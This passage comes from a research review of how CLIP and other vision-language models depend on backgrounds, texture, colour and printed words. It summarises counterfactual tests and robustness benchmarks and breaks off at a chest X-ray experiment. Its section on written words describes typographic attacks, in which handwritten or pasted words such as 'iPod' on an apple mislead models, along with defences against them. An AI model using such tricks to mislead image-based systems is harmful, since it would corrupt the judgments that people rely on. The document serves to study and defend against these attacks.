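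To check that these maps reflect what CLIP uses, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi replaced pixels with noise in order of importance and tracked accuracy on ImageNet. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the next best method. A smaller area is better, because replacing the pixels that matter should lower accuracy quickly.

They then classified CLIP's errors. For each wrong answer, they compared the importance map with an outline of the object and counted the error as background-driven if the map matched the background better. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the wrong class was a lookalike of the right one. On ImageNet photographs, 9.1% of the errors of CLIP ViT-B/16 were background-driven and 46.6% were confusions between lookalikes. In CounterAnimal, which contains animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds, the background-driven share was 6.2% in the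 easier half and 7.3% in the harder half, although CLIP made far more errors in the harder half.

These shares may understate the background's influence. The map shows which parts of the image contribute to its similarity to the answer CLIP gave, but CLIP's choice depends on the gap between that answer and the runner-up. If CLIP calls a jaguar a cheetah, most of the similarity may come from the animal's spotted coat, yet the grass behind it may have put "cheetah" slightly ahead of "jaguar". The method would count this as an object-driven error, even though replacing the grass would change the answer.

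The same researchers also built COVAR, a test that does replace backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens, which gave 33,000 images. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 23.8 points lower on these than on the original photographs. Some of that drop may come from flaws introduced by the editor, because the originals were unedited. Three classes lost more than 50 points and three lost almost nothing. Adding versions with the object shrunk, rotated, flipped or seen from another angle brought the total to 396,000 images.

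Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested 18 CLIP variants and related models. The table shows what share of errors were background-driven for some of these models. The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width in pixels.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, new background | Background-driven errors | Accuracy, object shrunk | Background-driven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
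| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/32 SigLIP2, WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 25.6% | 45.7% |
| ViT-H/14 at high resolution, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Larger models are more accurate, but backgrounds explain a similar share of their remaining errors. The researchers also conclude that smaller patches and carefully filtered training data such as DataComp reduce reliance on backgrounds, but the evidence is mixed. Among the DataComp models, backgrounds explained a much lower share of errors when patches were smaller, but this didn't hold for OpenAI's models on new backgrounds. With 32-pixel patches, the DataComp model had a higher share than OpenAI's. None of the 18 models is an ImageNet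 classifier, so COVAR can't show whether ImageNet classifiers depend on backgrounds more than these models do.

### Small and blurred objects

Shrinking the object had the strongest effect in COVAR. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, it raised background-driven errors from about 7% of all images to about 25%. This is not necessarily a fault, because a model should rely more on the surroundings when the object is hard to see. Doing so causes errors in an audit that uses deliberately misleading backgrounds.

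Singla and colleagues describe a case in which context helped a network recognise a matchstick from its flame, although most of the matchstick lay outside the photograph. But they also found 101 classes in which the network's object features and surrounding features conflicted. The surroundings tended to mislead the network in 84 of these classes and help it in 17.

To tell the two cases apart, a tester needs to know whether the model can still recognise the object at that size or degree of blur. The plain grey background in Li's experiment can serve as a control. If the model names a small bird on grey but not on a beach, it gave the beach more weight than the bird. If it fails on grey too, relying on the setting was reasonable.

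Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied object size and background together. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes by inpainting, and pasted the objects back at three sizes, either onto their own filled-in backgrounds or onto random ones. One of their models was trained on CLIP's image-text pairs and then on ImageNet labels, so it can be compared with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Each cell below gives accuracy for centred objects, first on their own backgrounds and then on random ones.

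| Share of image covered | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, stronger augmentation | ViT-Base, CLIP then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6% → 8.7% | 49.1% → 13.2% | 44.8% → 7.2% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% → 28.4% | 65.7% → 33.3% | 63.7% → 28.6% |
| 1/4 | 65.9% → 46.6% | 72.9% → 45.1% | 71.3% → 46.4% |

The model that started from CLIP beats the basic ResNet-50 by 5 to 7 points when objects keep their own backgrounds, but has no advantage on random ones. This pattern may come with better accuracy in general, since the ResNet-50 trained with stronger augmentation (more varied distortions of its training images) shows nearly the same pattern and is almost as accurate on ordinary ImageNet, at 80.3% against 81.9%. The result therefore doesn't establish that CLIP's pretraining taught the model to use context better without making it harder to mislead. Training on ImageNet labels could also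 have brought back shortcuts that zero-shot CLIP lacks.

Much of the reliance on context was avoidable even for the smallest objects. Fatima and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 that had recognised 11.8% of these objects on random backgrounds, using equal numbers of images for each object size, position and kind of background. It then recognised 54.6% on random backgrounds and 62.3% on the objects' own backgrounds, so many of the objects it had missed were recognisable. The improvement may be partly artificial, because the pasted rectangle always sat in the centre or the top right corner, and the network could learn to look there.

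### The same person in different settings

Generative vision-language models also answer questions about people, and the setting can influence these answers when it should not. Thoughtworks' *Cultural counterfactuals* presents a dataset of 59,827 images that show the same people in different settings. The people are synthetic and vary in race, age and gender. The settings are real photographs from six religious, eight national and three income categories. An image editor inserts each person into a setting from every category of one kind, so a religious set shows one person in Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Shinto, Hindu and Buddhist settings.

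The editor sometimes altered the person or hid the place. A filter based on CLIP discarded images that differed too much from the two source pictures. Another program then removed the person, and the generative model Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to identify the remaining background. Images that failed were regenerated, and people reviewed a sample. The background check ensures that the setting is visible, but it selects settings that one Qwen model recognises. This may favour the smaller Qwen model over the other four models tested, which were Gemma 3, InternVL3, LLaVA-1.6 and Molmo.

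Thoughtworks analysed more than nine million responses. For requests such as suggesting a salary or rent, the measure for setting c is

$$D_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\left(\bar{X}_s - X_{s,c}\right)$$

where S is the collection of image sets, $X_{s,c}$ the amount suggested for the person of set s in setting c, and $\bar{X}_s$ the average over all that person's settings. If a model suggested $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000 for one person in low-, middle- and high-income surroundings, the low-income setting would have a deviation of $10,000 below the average. Comparing each person only with themselves removes the effect of their appearance.

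The setting changed the salaries and rents that models suggested, but the direction of the change varied by model. Toxic responses occurred mostly with particular religions and low-income settings. Some backgrounds also made models refuse to answer more often, which can hide bias because a refusal contains nothing toxic. The models had more trouble identifying income than religion or nationality, so similar answers across the income sets may only mean that the model did not detect the difference.

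Some changes in these answers are justified. A person's neighbourhood is reasonable evidence of the rent they might pay, and salaries differ between countries. The religious sets give a clearer test, because standing in a mosque instead of a church should not affect a person's suggested salary.

Questions with a definite answer avoid this problem. Irawan (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, added misleading geographical cues, such as flags, to pictures of cultural items, and generative models became much less accurate at identifying the items. In a picture of the Filipino dish adobo with a Brazilian flag, the model's attention went much more to the flag than to the food. The models did better without the added cues, so they could recognise many of these items, and the cues led to errors on them.

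## Texture, colour and written words as cues

A tester can also keep the setting the same and change the object's texture or colour, or place a written word on it. A cat with elephant skin is still a cat, so a classifier's prediction should stay the same.

### Shape against texture

The cat with elephant skin comes from the cue-conflict test, with which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues showed that ImageNet classifiers favour texture. The test has 1,280 such images, made from 16 broad classes. Researchers leave out 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same class. They then count the answers that name the shape's class and those that name the texture's class:

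$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

If a model gives 600 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 300 answers that match neither, its shape bias is 67%, because the calculation excludes the last 300.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the test to generative models from 2023 and early 2024, which had to choose among the 16 classes. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP ViT-L/14 reached about 60%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 96% for people. The gap between CLIP and ResNet-50 is partly due to architecture. Gavrikov and colleagues note from earlier work that vision transformers rely on shape more than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 do, and that CLIP's training strengthens this reliance only in transformers.

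The language model can alter the image encoder's preference for shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 generative models with their own encoders and found differences in shape bias from −9.5 to +7.4 points, four of them statistically significant. The encoder's output therefore contains information about both cues, but the language model usually relies on one. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases.

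The prompt can shift shape bias further. Prompts that asked for the object's "shape" or "texture", or that another language model had optimised for the purpose, moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. The optimised prompts were tuned on the test images, so the range may be narrower elsewhere. Human shape bias also fell, to about 70%, when Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues told volunteers to ignore shape.

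### Problems with the cue-conflict test

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Limiting the answers to a few classes also hides poor recognition. When convolutional networks could choose from all their ImageNet classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People also had trouble with the textures. Their agreement on these was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

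Kim and colleagues instead show shapes and textures in separate images and record where the correct class ranks among all the model's answers. If $r_i$ is that rank for image i, the sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The test scores a correct class 1 if it ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks second. A basic ResNet-50 had almost no preference between shape and texture, with texture making up 0.49 of its combined sensitivity. Its texture preference on the older cue-conflict test was 0.77. Three OpenCLIP models preferred shape on the new test, but only one of them had a statistically significant preference on the cue-conflict test.

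These OpenCLIP results describe the image encoder with a classifier trained on top, and may not carry over to zero-shot classification. The shapes and textures also come from different classes, so a preference may partly reflect which classes are easier. Kim and colleagues found a shape preference in DINOv2, which learns from images alone, so captions aren't necessary for one, though they may still encourage it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance to label-based training moved image encoders from texture towards shape on a small cue-conflict set.

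The test by Burgert and colleagues avoids the conflict by removing one cue at a time. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and models kept.

| | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | Small patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 92.4% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.8% | 61.8% |
| DeiT | 92.6% | 96.9% | 73.0% |
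| CLIP ViT | 94.9% | 98.4% | 75.8% |

CLIP's results were closest to people's in all three columns, but DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, was only two or three points behind. Most of CLIP's advantage over the basic ResNet-50 may therefore come from its architecture and training recipe rather than from captions.

A high shape bias also doesn't show that a model recognises whole shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images built from the same pieces arranged into different objects. A model's ability to recognise both objects was largely unrelated to its shape bias. Training on repainted images raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this ability. The best models were versions of DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, so models can develop this ability when trained on images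 alone or with captions.

### Colour and material

Removing colour reduced CLIP's accuracy by less than 2% in that test, but the images came from only 16 broad classes, such as aeroplanes and knives, which differ clearly in shape. Colour mattered much more for the ResNet-50 networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images, where converting the test images to greyscale substantially lowered accuracy on most of the datasets. Greyscale also only removes colour, so a model that stays accurate without it may still be misled by an unusual colour.

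The text prompt can also introduce a colour assumption. Some users ask a language model to describe each class and add the descriptions to CLIP's prompts. For strawberries, the description includes "red", which is wrong for the colourless drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such descriptions count against the correct class on these drawings. Yet in the paper's tests with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, adding descriptions raised overall accuracy on the drawings from 31.6% to 33.8%, so gains elsewhere outweighed any harm to particular classes. The gain was smaller than on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 59.5%.

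Edits of varying strength can show how much change a model tolerates. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) studies whether people and vision-language models keep using a new name for an object as its appearance changes. It changes colour with a hue filter of increasing strength. To change material, it uses an image generator to give the object a new surface, such as slime, while preserving its shape, then blends the original and edited pictures in 20 steps. Because the name is made up, a model can't already associate it with a typical colour or material. Swapping the colours of two objects is a different test, because it changes which description is correct.

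### Written words

Because CLIP learned to read some printed words, a word placed on or beside an object can bias its answer towards that word. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It dates from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a study of individual units inside CLIP. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and suggested the attacks. In one example reported by The Decoder, CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. Adding the string "$$$" to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, an error OpenAI traced to a unit that responded to both piggy banks and that string.

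Training with a contrastive loss encourages a model to read text in images. If the caption of a book photo contains the book's title, a model that can read the cover can pick out that caption from thousands of others. Training on ImageNet labels encourages reading much less. A classifier may learn that a certain watermark often appears with one class, but nothing in its training connects the letters "iPod" to the class of that name.

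Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat words printed in their images. In LAION-2B, a public set of two billion captioned web images, about 55% of the images contained text. Around 15% of all caption words appeared in the image, or 30% when near matches counted. Erasing the text lowered the average similarity between these images and their captions from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing randomly chosen areas of similar shape lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different subsets. Those trained on captions that repeated printed words became good at matching text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. This is strong evidence that such captions cause CLIP's reliance on printed text.

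*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest set of photographed attacks. Each of its 1,162 photographs shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". In the control version, the researchers covered the word with the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. Each model had to choose between the object and the word. The 99 contrastive models were on average 26 points less accurate when the word was visible. The table shows accuracy for some of them and for several generative models.

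| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

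The models almost always recognised the object when the word was covered, so the object's appearance didn't cause the errors. OpenAI's CLIP models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because they usually chose the answer that matched the word rather than the object. The test may overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, since the misleading word was always one of only two possible answers.

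Filtering training data with CLIP may pass on its susceptibility to misleading written words. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on different versions of the same web collection. With the words visible, the model trained on the unfiltered version scored 88.7%, while one trained on image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. Poorer models may also resist misleading words because they read badly, so robustness to written words does not always indicate better object recognition.

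Lin and colleagues had found that a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B responded more strongly to printed words than OpenAI's did, but in SCAM OpenAI's models were more vulnerable. The tests differ in that Lin and colleagues put words on a blank background and measured how well the image matched the text, whereas in SCAM the word competed with an object.

For generative models, a larger language model seems to help. Both LLaVA models in the table use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder, which scored only 33.9% by itself, but the 34-billion-parameter version scored 26 points higher than the 7-billion one. The encoder's output must therefore retain enough information about the object for the language model to recover it. Other factors matter too, since Llama 3.2 Vision scored only 71.0% with 90 billion parameters.

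The encoder's role is less clear. Giving LLaVA an encoder that had done better in SCAM didn't clearly make it more robust, and it lowered general performance. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) intervened only on the parts of the encoder that carry written words. This substantially improved several generative models' answers under attack, so the encoder contributes to their errors.

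A similar intervention works on CLIP itself. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identified the attention heads that carry text. Attention heads are units within each transformer layer that gather information from different parts of the image. Suppressing the text-carrying heads improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% across five CLIP versions and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. However, the writing in an image is sometimes useful evidence, such as the label on a bottle.

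### Tracing CLIP's errors to its internal components

A tester who writes words on objects has to suspect in advance that words matter. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead looked inside CLIP for features that influenced its answers more than expected. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's internal image vector as a sum of a few simpler components:

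$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the direction of component j, $a_j$ is its activation, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. At most 64 of the 30,000 components are active for any image. The images that activate a component most strongly show what it responds to, such as snow or a watermark.

The next step estimates how much each component contributes to the similarity y between the image and a text. This is the amount by which y would fall if the component were switched off, which Dreyer and colleagues approximate as

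$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Suppose a photograph's similarity to "polar bear" is 0.29, a snow component has an activation of 2, and the similarity rises by 0.015 per unit of activation. The snow component then contributes about 0.03 of the similarity. To check such estimates, Dreyer and colleagues switched off components in order of estimated contribution, and the similarity fell much faster than it did when they used a random order.

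To find errors, they recorded each component's usual contribution on ImageNet photographs of a class, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. They then looked at photographs of other things that CLIP still matched strongly with the class name, and flagged components for which

$$\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

After checking the flagged components by hand, they had more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

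- 76 ambiguous names, such as "crane"
- 78 compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- 21 cases of text in the image
- 57 spurious correlations

The counts don't show how often each kind of error occurs in use, because one case may affect many images and another only a few.

Dreyer and colleagues used these cases to compare zero-shot CLIP with linear classifiers trained with ImageNet labels on the same CLIP image embeddings. They measured how reliably each ranked true examples of a class above the misleading images. Zero-shot CLIP resisted spurious correlations better but was worse with ambiguous names and text in images. Fuller class names helped with ambiguous names and compound nouns but made little difference with spurious correlations.

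A linear classifier handles names differently because it learns from pictures which kind of crane the label means. The comparison of spurious correlations is less even. Dreyer and colleagues included 50 misleading features that other researchers had already found in ImageNet, which a classifier trained on ImageNet labels has more opportunity to learn. But they found the remaining cases by searching for zero-shot CLIP's errors, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage.

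Dreyer and colleagues used a colour edit to confirm that a linear classifier can turn one of CLIP's features into a shortcut. They trained a classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin images. The component analysis suggested that the classifier treated a reddish background as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the test images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The researchers then trained another classifier while randomly varying the embeddings along the direction associated with red, and adding red lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points. Some sensitivity to red may be justified, because redness in the lesion itself can be a sign of melanoma.

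## The evidence that web-scale pretraining reduced reliance on shortcuts

The best-known evidence in CLIP's favour is less precise than a counterfactual edit. It comes from test sets that differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, such as collections of sketches. The case that web-scale pretraining made models less dependent on shortcuts rests on four premises:

1. CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers on variants of the ImageNet test set.
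2. Those variants measure reliance on shortcuts.
3. Similar images in the pretraining data don't explain CLIP's advantage.
4. Web-scale pretraining causes the advantage.

### CLIP on the ImageNet variants

In 2021, Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
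|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% |

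Some of these gaps are easy to misread. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 classes each, which helps explain why CLIP can score higher on paintings than on ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a similar network was bound to do badly on it. On ImageNetV2, the dataset closest to the original, CLIP lost 6 points and ResNet-101 lost 12.

In its post announcing CLIP, OpenAI suggested that ImageNet classifiers do well on ImageNet partly because they are trained for that one test. To check this, it trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets didn't improve.

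### Effective robustness

Comparing how many points two models lose is fair only if they start from the same accuracy, because more accurate models usually lose fewer points. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed effective robustness, which is accuracy on the variant beyond what accuracy on the original test set predicts:

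$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model f's accuracy on the original test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the variant, and β is a trend fitted to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The trend is roughly a straight line on a logit scale, where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b$$

Suppose w is 1 and b is −0.6. The trend then predicts 45% accuracy on the variant for a classifier that scores 60% on ImageNet, and 91% for one that scores 95%. If the classifiers match these predictions, they lose 15 and 4 points respectively, but both have an effective robustness of zero.

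Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the variant and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The expected scores on the invented trend are 69% and 83%, so the first model is 6 points above the trend and the second is 7 points below it, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the variant.

Before CLIP, few models did much better on natural variants of ImageNet than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on these variants, which contain unmodified images, and found that most techniques for improving robustness didn't help. The main exceptions had trained on much more data, but even a model trained on a billion Instagram images beat the prediction by only 1.5 points. CLIP's gains were much larger. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found such gains in zero-shot models trained on six different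 web collections, and found that further training on ImageNet reduced the gains but didn't remove them.

Effective robustness depends on which test set counts as the original. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet was the original test set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the original test set was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a test set that doesn't match its training data, so the trend predicts too low an accuracy for it on ImageNetV2.

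CLIP's gains shrank when Shi and colleagues predicted accuracy from both test sets together. Less of CLIP's advantage therefore needs a special explanation, but the raw scores don't change, and CLIP still recognises many sketches that ResNet-101 doesn't.

CLIP's advantage also seems to be specific to natural variants. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard ImageNet models on the paper's other tests. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found CLIP's vision transformers more vulnerable to random noise than transformers trained on labels. It traced the difference mainly to the constants that rescale pixel values before they enter the network, so this weakness probably has little to do with what CLIP learned from the web.

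### Whether the variants measure shortcuts

A sketch has no fur, colour or grass, so a classifier that depends on these should fail on it. ObjectNet's random backgrounds break the usual link between an object and its setting. The variants therefore penalise some shortcuts. But a model may also fail on sketches because it has seen too few of them, and its accuracy doesn't show which cause is responsible.

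In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) altered ImageNet to test separately whether pretraining reduces reliance on shortcuts and whether it helps with unfamiliar images. In one experiment, they added a colour tint that matched the class in the training images but not in the test images, so a model that relied on the tint would fail. In others, the test images were unfamiliar, for example because they had new tints or were upside down. They fine-tuned pretrained models, including CLIP, on the training images and compared them with a model trained from scratch. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness on the unfamiliar images but almost none against the misleading tint.

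Their analysis of a linear classifier suggests why. If fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights $w_{\text{init}}$, it ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

where $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the space that contains the fine-tuning images, $w^*_{\text{ref}}$ depends only on those images, and the last term is the part of the pretrained weights outside that space. Suppose the fine-tuning photographs were all taken by day, and most of the polar bears in them stand on snow. The amount of snow varies between photographs, so fine-tuning sets the weight on snow regardless of what the model had learned before. Darkness never appears, so pretraining still determines how the model handles photographs taken at night.

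Results on the real variants fit this account. Of 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, some were well above the trend on ImageNet-Sketch, but none was more than 1.8 points above it on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's. Changing the fine-tuning data was more effective against a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a more robust hair-colour classifier by fine-tuning on 64 balanced examples than by fine-tuning on the whole CelebA collection.

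All these models had been fine-tuned. Zero-shot CLIP isn't trained on the task's biased dataset, so it can't learn its shortcuts. This fits Dreyer and colleagues' finding that zero-shot CLIP was less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on its embeddings. CLIP may still have learned other shortcuts from web captions, and later tests such as CounterAnimal check for those directly. High scores on the variants are therefore better evidence that CLIP can handle unfamiliar kinds of images than that it doesn't use shortcuts.

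### Similar images in the pretraining data

CLIP might do well on sketches because the web contains so many of them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no similar image in that dataset.

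To measure the effect, they removed images similar to the test images and trained CLIP again. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION containing about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one was. The remaining data were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training set is, at least by the cosine similarity of CLIP's image embeddings.

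| Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| 8.3 million, close to Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| 5.7 million, close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| 12.4 million, close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier with 68% accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches. The CLIP model trained without images very similar to the sketches still scored about 30 points higher, so those images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

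But the deletions left many other sketches in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that distinguish photographs from renditions. They then used the classifiers to assemble 57 million images, almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on them. The table compares this model with two others trained on the same number of images. Each figure is an average over several test sets.

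| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost nearly half its accuracy on them and almost none on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so it may well persist at larger scales.

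The follow-up changed the conclusion for sketches and paintings, which CLIP recognises well largely because it trained on such images. The earlier conclusion still holds for the photographic variants (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), where the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION.

Training on drawings from the web may make CLIP rely less on texture as a shortcut. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made a ResNet-50 rely more on shape by training it on repainted pictures. Accuracy on sketches can't establish that drawings have a similar effect on CLIP, because a model could learn to recognise drawings and still rely on texture in photographs.

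### What causes the advantage

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss. To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP models on these photographs with the captions, and classifiers on the same photographs with class labels. Both followed roughly the same trend on most ImageNet variants, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

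They then kept the more varied images of YFCC-15M but removed most of the language. They pretrained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which learns to match differently distorted copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the variants, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness.

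The prompts didn't explain CLIP's robustness, and contrastive training on ImageNet's images produced little or no robustness. Earlier work had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of the training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on images that nobody has labelled.

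Later work found that the benefit of varied training data on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch comes largely from renditions, but no one has isolated what makes web photographs helpful on ObjectNet. More data of the same kind seems to add little. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), enlarging one CLIP model's training set from 400 million pairs to a full web crawl reduced its failures on ImageNet-R only from 9.5% to 8.3%. Architecture can also matter. *CLIMP* (2026) reports that CLIP-style models with a different image encoder, trained on about 12 million pairs, beat a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B on one ImageNet variant, ImageNet-O.

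Fang and colleagues' experiment may also have underestimated the benefit of captions. Xue and colleagues' theory predicts a benefit only from detailed captions, and Flickr titles such as "Silent Rocker", for a rocking chair, give little detail.

### A planted shortcut on chest X-rays

Radiologists' reports are much more detailed. Palepu and Beam (2022) used them in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* to test whether training with text makes a model less dependent on a shortcut that the text doesn't mention. They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart, and added symbols to about 90% of the training X-rays. In nine out of ten of the marked X-rays, the symbols matched the patient's conditions. In the rest, they matched the conditions the patient didn't have.

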